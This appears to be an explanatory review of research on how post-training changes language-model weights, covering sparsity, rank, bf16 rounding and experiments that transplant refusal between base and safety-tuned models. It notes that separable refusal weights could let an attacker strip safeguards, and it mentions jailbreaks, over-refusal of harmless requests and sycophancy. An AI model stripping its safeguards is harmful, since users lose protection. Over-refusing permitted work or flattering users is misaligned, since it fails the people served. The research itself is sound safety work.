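# Where post-training sits in a language model's weights, and whether alignment survives partial reversion or merging

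## Post-training, weight differences and how safety is measured

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, which is all the training after that, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Both phases adjust the same weights, so anyone who has both versions can subtract one from the other to see what post-training changed. Researchers use such comparisons to study where safety behaviour sits in a model, and whether it survives when someone moves the weights part of the way back to the base model, merges them with another model's weights or trains them further. Most of their evidence concerns one behaviour, refusal,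 in openly released models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of a few dozen layers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added.

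Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens by reading from the stream at earlier positions and writing to it at the current one. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately.

Both parts read and write using weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying a vector by a weight matrix gives a new vector whose entries are weighted sums of the old ones. In the models that dominate this research, each layer has seven large matrices, four in the attention part (query, key, value and output) and three in the MLP (gate, up and down). *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) counts 168 of them in a Qwen model with half a billion weights and 252 in one with 8 billion. A claim that some behaviour sits in the MLP of layer 10 is therefore a claim about three matrices. Such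 claims need care because all layers share one stream, so changing an early matrix alters the input of every later layer.

### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, typically over 5 to 50 trillion tokens. Lambert's *Lecture 1* compares how two models continue the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives the name and then goes on to the governor of Florida. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model derived from it, gives a complete answer with the dates of the presidency and stops.

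Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate good responses to a set of prompts. Preference training then uses comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to these choices and train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model's behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Models learn to refuse mostly from the SFT examples and the preference pairs.

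*Tulu 3* (2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task, and an automatic check scores the attempts in place of a reward model, for example by comparing them with the known answer to a mathematics problem. RLVR is meant to improve skill, but it can also disrupt other behaviour. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists less willingness to abstain and poorer calibration among RLVR's side effects.

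Any of these stages can adjust every weight, or only a small addition to the weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, the original matrix $W_0$ stays frozen and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product joins it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, and $B$ and $A$ share an inner dimension $r$ of 8, training updates about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Whether such a small addition is enough depends on the data. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets but falls behind when a dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity. It also reports that in reinforcement learning on mathematics, LoRA matches full fine-tuning even with $r = 1$.

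### The weight difference

Write $\theta$ for all of a model's weights together. The weight difference is

$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

and $\Delta W$ is the part of it that belongs to one matrix. Adding the whole of $\Delta$ to the base model gives back the post-trained model exactly. Adding a fraction of it, or adding it to some other model, is the starting point of task arithmetic and of merging, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define as combining the parameters of several networks without additional training.

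The simplest summary of $\Delta W$ is its size, measured here by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Altaf made this comparison for seven released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and the difference was between 1% and 13% as large as the weights. Changes of the same size can have very different effects. Altaf added random numbers to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the real post-training change in each matrix. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real change produces the released assistant, which scores 64.5% with its own prompt format.

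Sparsity is the share of entries that did not change, or changed by less than some tolerance. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares two training methods with a tolerance of 0.00001. About 88% of entries stayed within it under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, compared with 2% to 4% under evolution strategies, which try out random changes to the weights. Rounding may account for part of any such figure. Most released models store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight significant bits, so a small enough adjustment is rounded away. In Altaf's first runs, which kept the weights in bf16 during training, 77% to 98% of them never changed.

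Rank is the hardest of the three measures to grasp, and it needs singular value decomposition (SVD). This decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple routes. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, describe each route as leading from an input pattern to an output pattern, with a number, the singular value, for its strength. Take a tiny weight difference:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

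The input $(1, 1)$ comes out as $(8, 8)$, eight times as long. The input $(1, -1)$ comes out as $(2, -2)$, twice as long. Every other input is a mixture of these two, so the matrix consists of one route of strength 8 and one of strength 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

(Here each output pattern matches its input pattern, but in general they differ.) The rank is the number of routes with a strength above zero. Here it is 2, the maximum for a two-by-two matrix. The squared strengths, 64 and 4, add up to the squared norm, 68, so the first route holds 94% of what researchers call the energy. Stable rank measures this imbalance by dividing the squared norm by the square of the largest singular value, which gives 68/64, or about 1.06.

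The small matrix therefore has full rank, but almost all of its effect is along one direction. Real weight differences are similar. Altaf fine-tuned a Qwen base model on 10,000 instruction examples and found that 97% of the possible routes had at least 1% of the top route's strength. The figure for pure noise is 99.6%, so by that count the change looked almost random. But its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Papers that call post-training changes "nearly full-rank" and papers that call them concentrated can therefore both be right, and a rank figure is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used and its value for a random matrix. The weak routes are also too large in combination to leave out of an accurate copy. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports that a low-rank copy of the difference accurate to within 5% took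 more storage than the original block in 87 of 88 cases. The question of rank hardly arises for a LoRA-trained model, because the method caps the rank of the change at $r$.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Subtracting the base model's weights from the post-trained model's weights shows where the weights changed, but not which of the changed weights a behaviour depends on or whether one can alter that behaviour without affecting others.

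To find out what a behaviour depends on, researchers have to remove part of $\Delta$, or copy part of it into the base model, and then run the result. Qi and colleagues did this for skill at mathematics. They used the SVD of each pretrained matrix to split every weight difference into a part that strengthens or weakens existing routes from inputs to outputs and a remainder that connects them in new ways. Heavier training can put more of the change into route strengths. Yet in 24 of the 25 training steps that had improved the model, discarding that part left the average score within 4.3 points of the full model's. The exception was a small model trained to imitate the far larger DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points and whose output got stuck in loops of second-guessing. An easily visible change in the weights can therefore have little effect on performance, though occasionally the model depends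 on it. Copying a part into the base model tests whether that part is enough to produce the behaviour, while removing it from the post-trained model tests whether the behaviour needs it. The two tests can give different answers, because if two parts do the same job, either may be enough to produce the behaviour, and removing only one may leave it intact.

Weights that produce one behaviour may also affect others. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied all the MLP matrices of RealSafe-R1-7B, a model with extra safety training, into the model it was trained from. (They call this parent model the base, although it had already been fine-tuned for reasoning.) The modified parent refused 19 of 30 harmful requests that RealSafe refuses and the original parent answers. It also refused 11 of 30 harmless requests chosen in the same way. Copying the attention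 matrices transferred 5 of the refusals of harmful requests and none of the refusals of harmless ones. In this pair of models, the MLP weights that carry appropriate refusals also carry excessive ones.

If refusal is separable, meaning that it depends on weights that little else uses, an attacker can easily remove it and keep a capable model. A developer could also protect those weights during later training or restore them afterwards.

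### Refusal, attack success and over-refusal

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share that draws a harmful answer, and researchers often measure it on jailbreaks, which are requests reworded or padded to get past the model's training. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because some replies neither refuse nor give useful harmful information. Zong and colleagues track these separately as acceptable safe answers. A model damaged by careless editing may produce gibberish, which scores zero on both measures, so a low attack success rate means little without a test of whether the model still works.

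Over-refusal, the opposite failure, means declining harmless requests. Lambert gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Linux process, which is a routine way to stop a program. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful requests, so careful studies also report how often a model refuses harmless ones. AdvBench contains only harmful instructions, OR-Bench contains harmless ones that are likely to trigger refusals, and TwinPrompt and SGXSTest pair harmful prompts with harmless ones.

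Refusal rates from different studies are rarely directly comparable, because studies may identify refusals using a list of stock phrases, another language model or a human reader. Zong and colleagues read every answer by hand, which kept their samples small. With 30 prompts, a rate of 63% has a margin of error of roughly 17 points either way. They also kept only requests on which the two parent models disagree, so their figures measure how much of that difference a transplant carries over, not how often a model would refuse in ordinary use.

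Researchers often study refusal, partly because it is easy to score. An aligned model should also be honest, avoid sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and, when it acts as an agent with tools, stay within the limits it has been given. Post-training does not affect all of these in the same way. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for directions in the models' internal activity that mark true statements and harmful requests. The direction for truth was nearly the same before and after post-training, while the one for refusal differed.

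A model's honesty can also change in ways that refusal tests don't measure. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states distinguished the two well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. On a different task, judging negated statements, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. Post-training can also produce sycophancy, because a reward model that favours agreeable answers trains the model to agree. A model that keeps its refusal rate after merging may have changed in any of these respects.

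### Why the research needs matched pairs

All of this work requires the weights of both models, so outside researchers cannot do it on the leading closed systems or on some open ones. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olmo 3* that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model. Researchers therefore rely on families such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemma, and especially on models with a published checkpoint after every training stage. Olmo 3 has checkpoints for pretraining, SFT, DPO and RLVR, so researchers can compute a separate weight difference for each stage.

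The difference between two models' weights is meaningful only if one was trained from the other. Song and Zheng explain that networks that start from different random weights can hold equivalent units in different places, so subtracting one from the other compares unrelated numbers. Public labels do not always identify the true parent. Altaf found that the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base, where a true parent gives 0.99 or more. The real parent was in a side branch of the repository. Rank measures would not have exposed the error, because the stable rank was 0.077 of the maximum for the difference between the unrelated models and 0.080 for the genuine difference. A similar mistake is possible with the InternLM2 family, where according to *Coopshift* (2026) the SFT model descends from one of two released base versions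 and the other went through additional pretraining.

Even with the correct pair of checkpoints, the weight difference misses some of what makes a model an assistant. Late in pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues mixed in instruction data and worked examples of reasoning to prepare Olmo 3 for post-training. Whatever the base model learned from them is already in $\theta_{\text{base}}$, so subtraction removes it.

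## Measuring the weight differences: size, sparsity, rank and depth

Researchers can use checkpoints from each stage of training to divide the total weight difference among the stages. Qi and colleagues did this for 12 sequences of models that went from a base model through SFT to reinforcement learning (RL). SFT accounted for nearly all of the change. The change from RL was between 0.004 and 0.17 times as large as the total, so even the largest contributed only about 3% of the squared norm. Small weight changes can still noticeably affect what a model can do, since 15 of the 25 training stages that improved mathematics scores by at least a point were RL stages.

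### How many weights change

The best-known claim about these differences is that RL changes only a small share of a model's weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after training with seven algorithms. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, which they summarize as changing 5% to 30% of the model. The SFT stages they examined left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They count DPO and other kinds of preference training as RL, so their results also cover a stage in which models learn to refuse. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tülu 3 8B and 95.2% in the 70B version.

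The changed weights were spread across the layers, and nearly every matrix had a similar share of them. Only the layer normalization parameters, which rescale the residual stream, hardly changed. The weight differences were also close to full rank, averaging 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum in the four models tested. Even a very sparse difference can have full rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can reach it with one nonzero entry in each row and column, or 0.02% of its entries, so changing 5% of the entries in scattered places is more than enough.

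A high rank also does not mean the model needs all those directions. According to *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), Wei and colleagues found that a rank-1 approximation of the RLVR weight difference captures most of its benefit. This fits the earlier finding that rank-1 LoRA can match full fine-tuning in RL on mathematics.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. With DPO, 94% of the weights ended up the same as in the full run, and with an RL method called PRIME, 90.5% did. The models trained this way scored slightly better on average. The experiment shows that training did not need to visibly change the frozen weights, although identifying those weights required a complete training run first.

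RL does not always leave more weights unchanged than SFT. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, counted unchanged weights in SFT and RLVR models, using the same tolerance of 0.00001 as Mukherjee and colleagues. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored bf16 value was identical. The table gives some of their figures, including the second count for models that both groups examined.

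| Trained model | Starting model | Training | Unchanged, tolerance of 0.00001 | Unchanged, identical in bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen 1.5B | SFT | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| lul-SFT | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 12.1% | |
| MiniMath | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 60.4% | |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR | 70.3% | 45.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR | 77.4% | 53.8% |
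| Satori-SFT-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT | 21.8% | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-GPG | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR | 46.5% | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR | 76.7% | |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR | 85.7% | |

The exceptions to this pattern are MiniMath and Satori among the SFT models and the GPG model among the RL models. MiniMath, trained only by imitation, kept more of its weights unchanged than the GPG model did.

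Mukherjee and colleagues offer a possible reason. They found that the training data mattered more than the type of algorithm. When they fine-tuned a Qwen model on its own correct answers, a form of SFT, 91.2% of its weights stayed the same, compared with only about 7% when DPO used text unlike the model's own output. Training on text to which the model already assigns a high probability requires little adjustment. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model hardly affected the result (68.8% of weights were unchanged without it and 69.8% with it).

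The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the counting rule. A fixed tolerance is too loose for small weights, because a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 still counts as unchanged. In Mukherjee and colleagues' appendix, tightening the tolerance to 0.00000001 cut the share from 96% to 72% in one model and from 81% to 52% in another. The exact comparison lowers the figures for DeepCoder and DeepScaleR by more than 20 points, but across their whole collection Zhu and colleagues still found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 19% after SFT.

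*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT and RL changed a comparable proportion of the weights in Qwen3 models. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that 18.8% of the weights in Qwen3-14B were unchanged after SFT and 68.3% after RL. The results may differ because of how the weights were stored or compared, so it matters why some weights were unchanged.

### Why reinforcement learning makes small changes

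Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern in three steps, which they call gates. The first concerns the size of each update. RLVR raises the probability of the model's own successful answers a little at a time, so the output probabilities stay close to what they were before the step. The usual measure of how far they move is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights, it is approximately

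$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F \Delta$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to a change in each direction. If a step may move the output by at most $K$, and the sensitivity is at least $\mu$ in every direction the step can take, then

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

Limiting how much the output changes therefore also limits how much the weights change. This holds even without an explicit KL penalty, because the common RL algorithms remove the incentive to change any token's probability too much in one step. SFT has no such limit, since its training text may be very unlike anything the model would write. However, the limit in RL applies only to a single step, and many small steps in the same direction can still add up to a large change.

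The second step explains where the weights change. The same formula allows longer moves in directions that affect the output less, so a move can be 10 times as long if the sensitivity is 100 times lower. Zhu and colleagues argue that pretraining fixes which directions are sensitive, so RL runs on different data end up changing the same parts of a model. They could not measure sensitivity directly in models that write long chains of reasoning, so they rebuilt each matrix from only its strongest SVD components and took the largest entries of the result, which they call principal weights. Earlier work had shown that disturbing these weights badly damages reasoning.

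RL changed principal weights less often than chance would predict and small weights more often. In Qwen3-8B, the strongest routes kept almost the same strength and direction after RL, while SFT altered them considerably more. Zhu and colleagues call the RL pattern "off-principal" and found it again in agents trained to use tools and in models trained with DPO. They tested the pattern's importance by restricting which weights RL could train. Training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, nearly matched full training. Training only the principal half gave the worst results of the restrictions they tried.

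To test whether the pretrained model's structure influences which weights RL changes, researchers rearranged the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computed. After RL, the changed positions in those two layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap in the other layers remained high.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the maps of changed positions include only changes large enough to appear in bf16. As the next step explains, changes appear more easily in small weights. Principal weights tend to be large, so rounding alone would make RL seem to avoid them. The rearrangement has a similar problem, because it also moves the small weights to new positions. The comparison of SVD routes does not depend on these maps, but the SFT changes were much larger overall, and larger changes should turn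 the routes further.

Qi and colleagues also found a less clear division between SFT and RL. They compared each matrix's singular values before and after every training step, and the cosine similarity was above 0.9999 every time, including after SFT. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' result, because cosine similarity doesn't change when all the values grow or shrink by the same factor, while Zhu and colleagues' measure does. But when Qi and colleagues compared an SFT run and an RL run under controlled conditions, the two weight differences were almost identical in size and direction. The data and the amount of training may matter more than whether the method is SFT or RL.

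### How rounding produces unchanged weights

The third step in the explanation is rounding. The bf16 format can represent only certain numbers, and the gaps between them grow with the size of the number. Neighbouring values are 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2, but only 0.00006 apart around 0.01. As a rule of thumb, an update has to be larger than about 1/256 of the weight to change the stored value.

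Suppose training adds 0.0001 to a weight of 1.0. The next value that bf16 can represent is 1.0078, so 1.0001 rounds back to 1.0 and the update is lost. If training adds the same 0.0001 to a weight near 0.01, the stored value rises from about 0.01001 to 0.01013. The two updates are the same size, but only the second weight differs between checkpoints.

Whether the lost amount can be recovered depends on the training software. Some programs apply updates directly to the bf16 weights, which loses it permanently. Most RL software adds every update to a more precise 32-bit master copy, then makes a new bf16 copy for running the model, so small updates accumulate. If training keeps adding 0.0001 to the weight of 1.0, the master copy passes the midpoint between 1.0 and 1.0078 at the fortieth step, and the bf16 copy jumps to 1.0078.

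Actual RL updates are much smaller than this. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, used a typical learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) of 0.000003. With Adam, the standard optimizer, a weight usually moves by about that much per step, so a single step changes the rounded bf16 copy only for weights smaller than about 0.0008. In five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same at each step, even though training was adjusting about 99% of the weights. This contradicts the idea that RL leaves most of a model alone, since most of the adjustments are just too small to appear in the rounded copy.

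Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding amplifies the sparsity rather than causing it. They reason that the 32-bit master copy preserves small updates, so a weight that is repeatedly updated in one direction will eventually change in bf16 too. They conclude that weights that still look unchanged after thousands of steps must have received weak or inconsistent updates. But they also found that the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky cite an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) in which training entirely in 32 bits eliminated the sparsity. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that updates to a 32-bit master copy can change every weight.

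The exact zeros come from rounding, so a statement that RL changes 20% of a model's weights applies to the model as stored in a particular format. But rounding cannot explain why most SFT models stored in the same format have so few zeros. The number of zeros also depends on the size of the accumulated updates, which depends on the training data, the learning rate and the optimizer. Developers usually choose lower learning rates for RL than for SFT because RL becomes unstable at high ones. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports much sparser changes with plain gradient descent, which does not enlarge small updates as Adam does.

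Updates that vanish in rounding can still matter. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, gave two copies of a model the same 64 logic puzzles. One training step raised the 32-bit copy's accuracy from 17% to 84%, while the bf16 copy was still at 19% after three steps. After longer training, however, the 32-bit master sometimes scored 12 to 50 points below its own bf16 copy, because the training had been using answers from the bf16 version. The weight difference an outside researcher calculates can therefore depend on which copy the developer released.

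### Whether separate runs change the same weights

Different RL runs change more of the same weights than chance would predict, but researchers could find the important weights once and reuse the result only if RL always changed the same ones in the same way. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR models that shared a starting point but differed in training data and algorithm. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the positions that changed in either of two models changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different random seeds, and about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

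Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of RLVR models and found that, within each pair, the two models' weight changes were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity close to zero) in almost every layer. Changes can be orthogonal even when they largely affect the same weights. For example, if one run adds 1 to each of two weights, and another adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second, the two changes are orthogonal.

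Wu and colleagues conclude that each run finds its own shortcut to better reasoning, and they connect this with the poor performance of merged RLVR models. Near-orthogonality alone is not enough to support that conclusion, because unrelated changes to large matrices are nearly orthogonal anyway. The cosine similarity between two random changes to a matrix with 16.8 million entries is typically within about 0.0002 of zero. Near-orthogonality does show that the runs have little in common beyond the positions of the weights they change.

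Qi and colleagues allowed for this by comparing their results with random changes of the same dimensions. They tested whether RL continues in the direction SFT took, looking only at the part of each change that connects existing routes in new ways. The two directions were nearly orthogonal in all 12 sequences, but in nine the small remaining similarity differed from chance. It was positive in three of these and negative in six, which means that RL had undone a little of what SFT had done in those six. When SFT and RL started separately from the same base model, their changes were considerably more alike. The six negative cases raise a safety concern because SFT is one of the stages that teach refusal. But the measurement covers the whole weight difference, so it cannot show whether RL weakened refusals, mathematical habits or a style of answering.

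### Which layers change most

Wu and colleagues found that RLVR changed layers by similar amounts regardless of their depth. It made only small changes to the token embeddings, which turn input tokens into vectors, and to the output head, which turns the final vector into next-token probabilities. SFT changed the output head considerably more than RLVR did.

SFT also tends to change later layers more than early ones. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned OLMo 2 and Mistral models and measured the norm of the change in each layer. In OLMo 2 13B, the norm was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and exceeded 0.10 in the last layer. They suggest that the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens as it passes back through the network.

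Their measure includes only the four attention matrices in each layer and omits the MLP, which holds about two-thirds of a layer's weights in a typical 7B model. This is a serious gap for studying safety, because the MLP matrices accounted for most of the transferred refusals in Zong and colleagues' experiment. The measure is also absolute, so a layer with larger weights can show a larger change even if it hasn't changed proportionally more.

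*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025), a much bigger study, found the same rise towards the output, with the largest weight changes in the upper layers. The researchers fine-tuned 12 base models to produce 1,070 models, most of them trained on a single dataset for general instructions, coding, mathematics or traditional language tasks. The correlation between the size of the weight change and the improvement on benchmarks peaked about 60% of the way through the network. Weight changes were also most similar across models in that region.

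This correlation does not prove that the middle layers produced the improvement, because a dataset that suits the model might both improve the scores and change the middle layers more. Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence by training LoRA adapters in selected layers while keeping the number of trainable weights roughly constant. OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5% on GSM8K with adapters in one intermediate fifth of its layers, compared with 28% with adapters in all layers. The 1B model scored 13.5% with adapters in only the last fifth, compared with 19% with adapters in all layers, even though the last layers change most when all layers are trained.

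These results cover mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Neither study relates the change in a layer to how often a model refuses, so they leave open how important the middle layers are for safety.

### Large changes that matter little

Subtraction alone cannot show which changes affect behaviour, so Qi and colleagues added a control to their removal tests. In one sequence, an unusually large part of the change from training was in the strengths of existing routes. Removing that part lowered performance by 4.3 points, less than the 15.2 points lost when they removed a random part of the same size.

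Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch between layers in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. They studied six pairs of base and reasoning-trained models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families. In each model, they measured how similar the internal activity at each layer was to the activity everywhere else, and summarized the result as one coordinate per layer. The distance these coordinates moved after training, which the paper calls displacement, was concentrated in a block of neighbouring layers that made up 15% to 35% of the model.

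The weight changes had no corresponding peak. Lee and colleagues ranked the layers by displacement and by relative weight change, for both reasoning training and ordinary instruction training. The median correlation between the two rankings was −0.014 across 12 comparisons, so the size of a layer's weight change essentially did not predict its displacement.

Displacement is also an imperfect guide, because it depends on the text used to measure it. Blocks chosen using harder competition problems were less useful than those chosen using easier ones. Still, when Lee and colleagues copied blocks of layers from the reasoning models into instruction-tuned models, the original displacement-based blocks gave higher average accuracy in mathematics than equally wide blocks chosen for their large weight changes. This was true in all 18 combinations of model and test.

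## Swapping parts between base and post-trained models

When Lee and colleagues copied reasoning layers into instruction-tuned models, they were building hybrid models, which take some layers or matrices from one parent and the rest from another. A hybrid of a base model and its post-trained version has the weights

$$\theta_{\text{hybrid}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + m \odot \Delta$$

where $m$ contains a 1 for every weight that comes from the post-trained model and a 0 for every other weight, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If $m$ is all zeros the result is the base model, and if it is all ones the result is the post-trained model. Researchers choose a pattern in between, run the hybrid and see which parent it behaves like.

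Running a hybrid that combines parts of both models tests what the swapped weights do, which subtracting one model's weights from the other's does not. The hybrid needs no extra training because the post-trained model started from the base model's weights, and each layer still receives input in roughly the form it learned to use.

Swapping parts is informative only for a behaviour on which the parents clearly differ. Zhao and colleagues exchanged blocks of layers between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 and Mistral models and ran the hybrids on general benchmarks. In OLMo 2 13B, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points, and swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.2. Swapping middle layers raised it by 0.3 points. The same inverted U appeared in other models and datasets, but these MMLU changes are all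 smaller than the sampling error of a single score, which is around 0.4 points for the test's roughly 14,000 questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effects are so small because the parents' internal representations hardly differ.

### Transplanting refusal

Zong and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only prompts on which the two parent models disagree, up to 30 from each benchmark. They used two pairs of models. The first was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, a 28-layer model derived from it. RealSafe's developers gave it safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreaks. The second was Llama-3.1-8B and saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-tuned Llama with 32 layers. The researchers later filtered a larger set for the RealSafe pair in the same way, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

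Because of this filter, the parent gives close to 0 refusals and the aligned model close to 100, so the number of refusals after a transplant is roughly the percentage of the gap that the transplant closes. The table gives the results for the larger set.

| Weights copied from RealSafe into its parent | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All attention matrices | 8 | 2 |
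| All MLP matrices | 61 | 33 |
| First five layers, complete | 8 | 0 |
| Middle five layers, complete | 8 | 0 |
| Last five layers, complete | 8 | 0 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

As in the smaller test, the MLP matrices account for far more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests than the attention matrices. Neither set alone is enough to reproduce all of RealSafe's refusals. RealSafe refused all 100 requests, but at least 31 were refused by neither hybrid, even if the 8 and the 61 requests do not overlap.

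The Llama pair gave a similar result on the smaller sets. With the MLP matrices transplanted, the hybrid refused 21 of 30 harmful requests from TwinPrompt, 4 of 30 from SGXSTest and 17 of 30 from AdvBench. With the attention matrices transplanted, it refused 5 from TwinPrompt and none from the other two sets. The MLP transplant caused no over-refusal on TwinPrompt, but only five harmless prompts had passed the filter there.

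Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP matrices into blocks of four neighbouring layers and copied one block at a time. On the larger RealSafe set, copying layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) produced the most refusals, 13 of 100, with only one harmless request refused. Layers 20 to 23 produced 11, layers 4 to 7 produced 8, and the other four blocks produced between 4 and 7.

A greedy search tested how blocks combine. It starts with the best single block and repeatedly adds whichever remaining block raises refusals the most. For seven blocks, this takes 28 trials, compared with 128 to test every combination. Refusals rose from 13 with one block to 29, 42, 52, 54 and then 64 with six blocks. Adding the last block, layers 0 to 3, lowered the count to 61.

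Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1 to 33 as the number of blocks increased from one to seven. However, the search on harmless prompts added the blocks in a different order, so the six-block hybrid that refused 23 of them is not the one that refused 64 harmful requests. A smaller test on TwinPrompt used the same order for both kinds of request. Its six-block hybrid refused 24 of 30 harmful requests and 9 of 30 harmless ones, while the full MLP transplant refused 19 and 11.

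### How local is refusal?

From these results, Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is concentrated in the MLP matrices, especially in layers 8 to 11. The evidence for those layers in particular is weak. The best block contains a seventh of the MLP weights and produced about a fifth as many refusals as the full MLP transplant. Copying five complete layers from the middle of the model produced no more refusals than copying the first five or the last five.

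The results from swapping halves of the network don't support a single location either. In the RealSafe pair, the second half gave more refusals than the first, although layers 8 to 11 are in the first half. In the Llama pair, the first half gave more refusals overall, with 18, 2 and 10 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0, 2 and 0 for the second half.

The greedy search picked layers 8 to 11 first in all six combinations of model pair and benchmark, which is the strongest argument for that block, but the margins were tiny. The block led by a single refusal in four of the searches and tied in the other two, where the count of other safe answers broke the tie. In the Llama pair, it produced 2, 0 and 1 refusals out of 30 on the three benchmarks, and all the other blocks together produced one. Six first places are unlikely to be pure luck, so the block may well have a small advantage, but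 they do not show that much of the model's refusal depends on it.

Random variation between runs is also a problem, because the models' answers were sampled with some randomness. For example, Zong and colleagues tested three greedy orders from the RealSafe pair on harmless OR-Bench prompts. Once all seven blocks are in place, the three hybrids are the same model, yet their over-refusal counts were 3, 3 and 6 out of 30.

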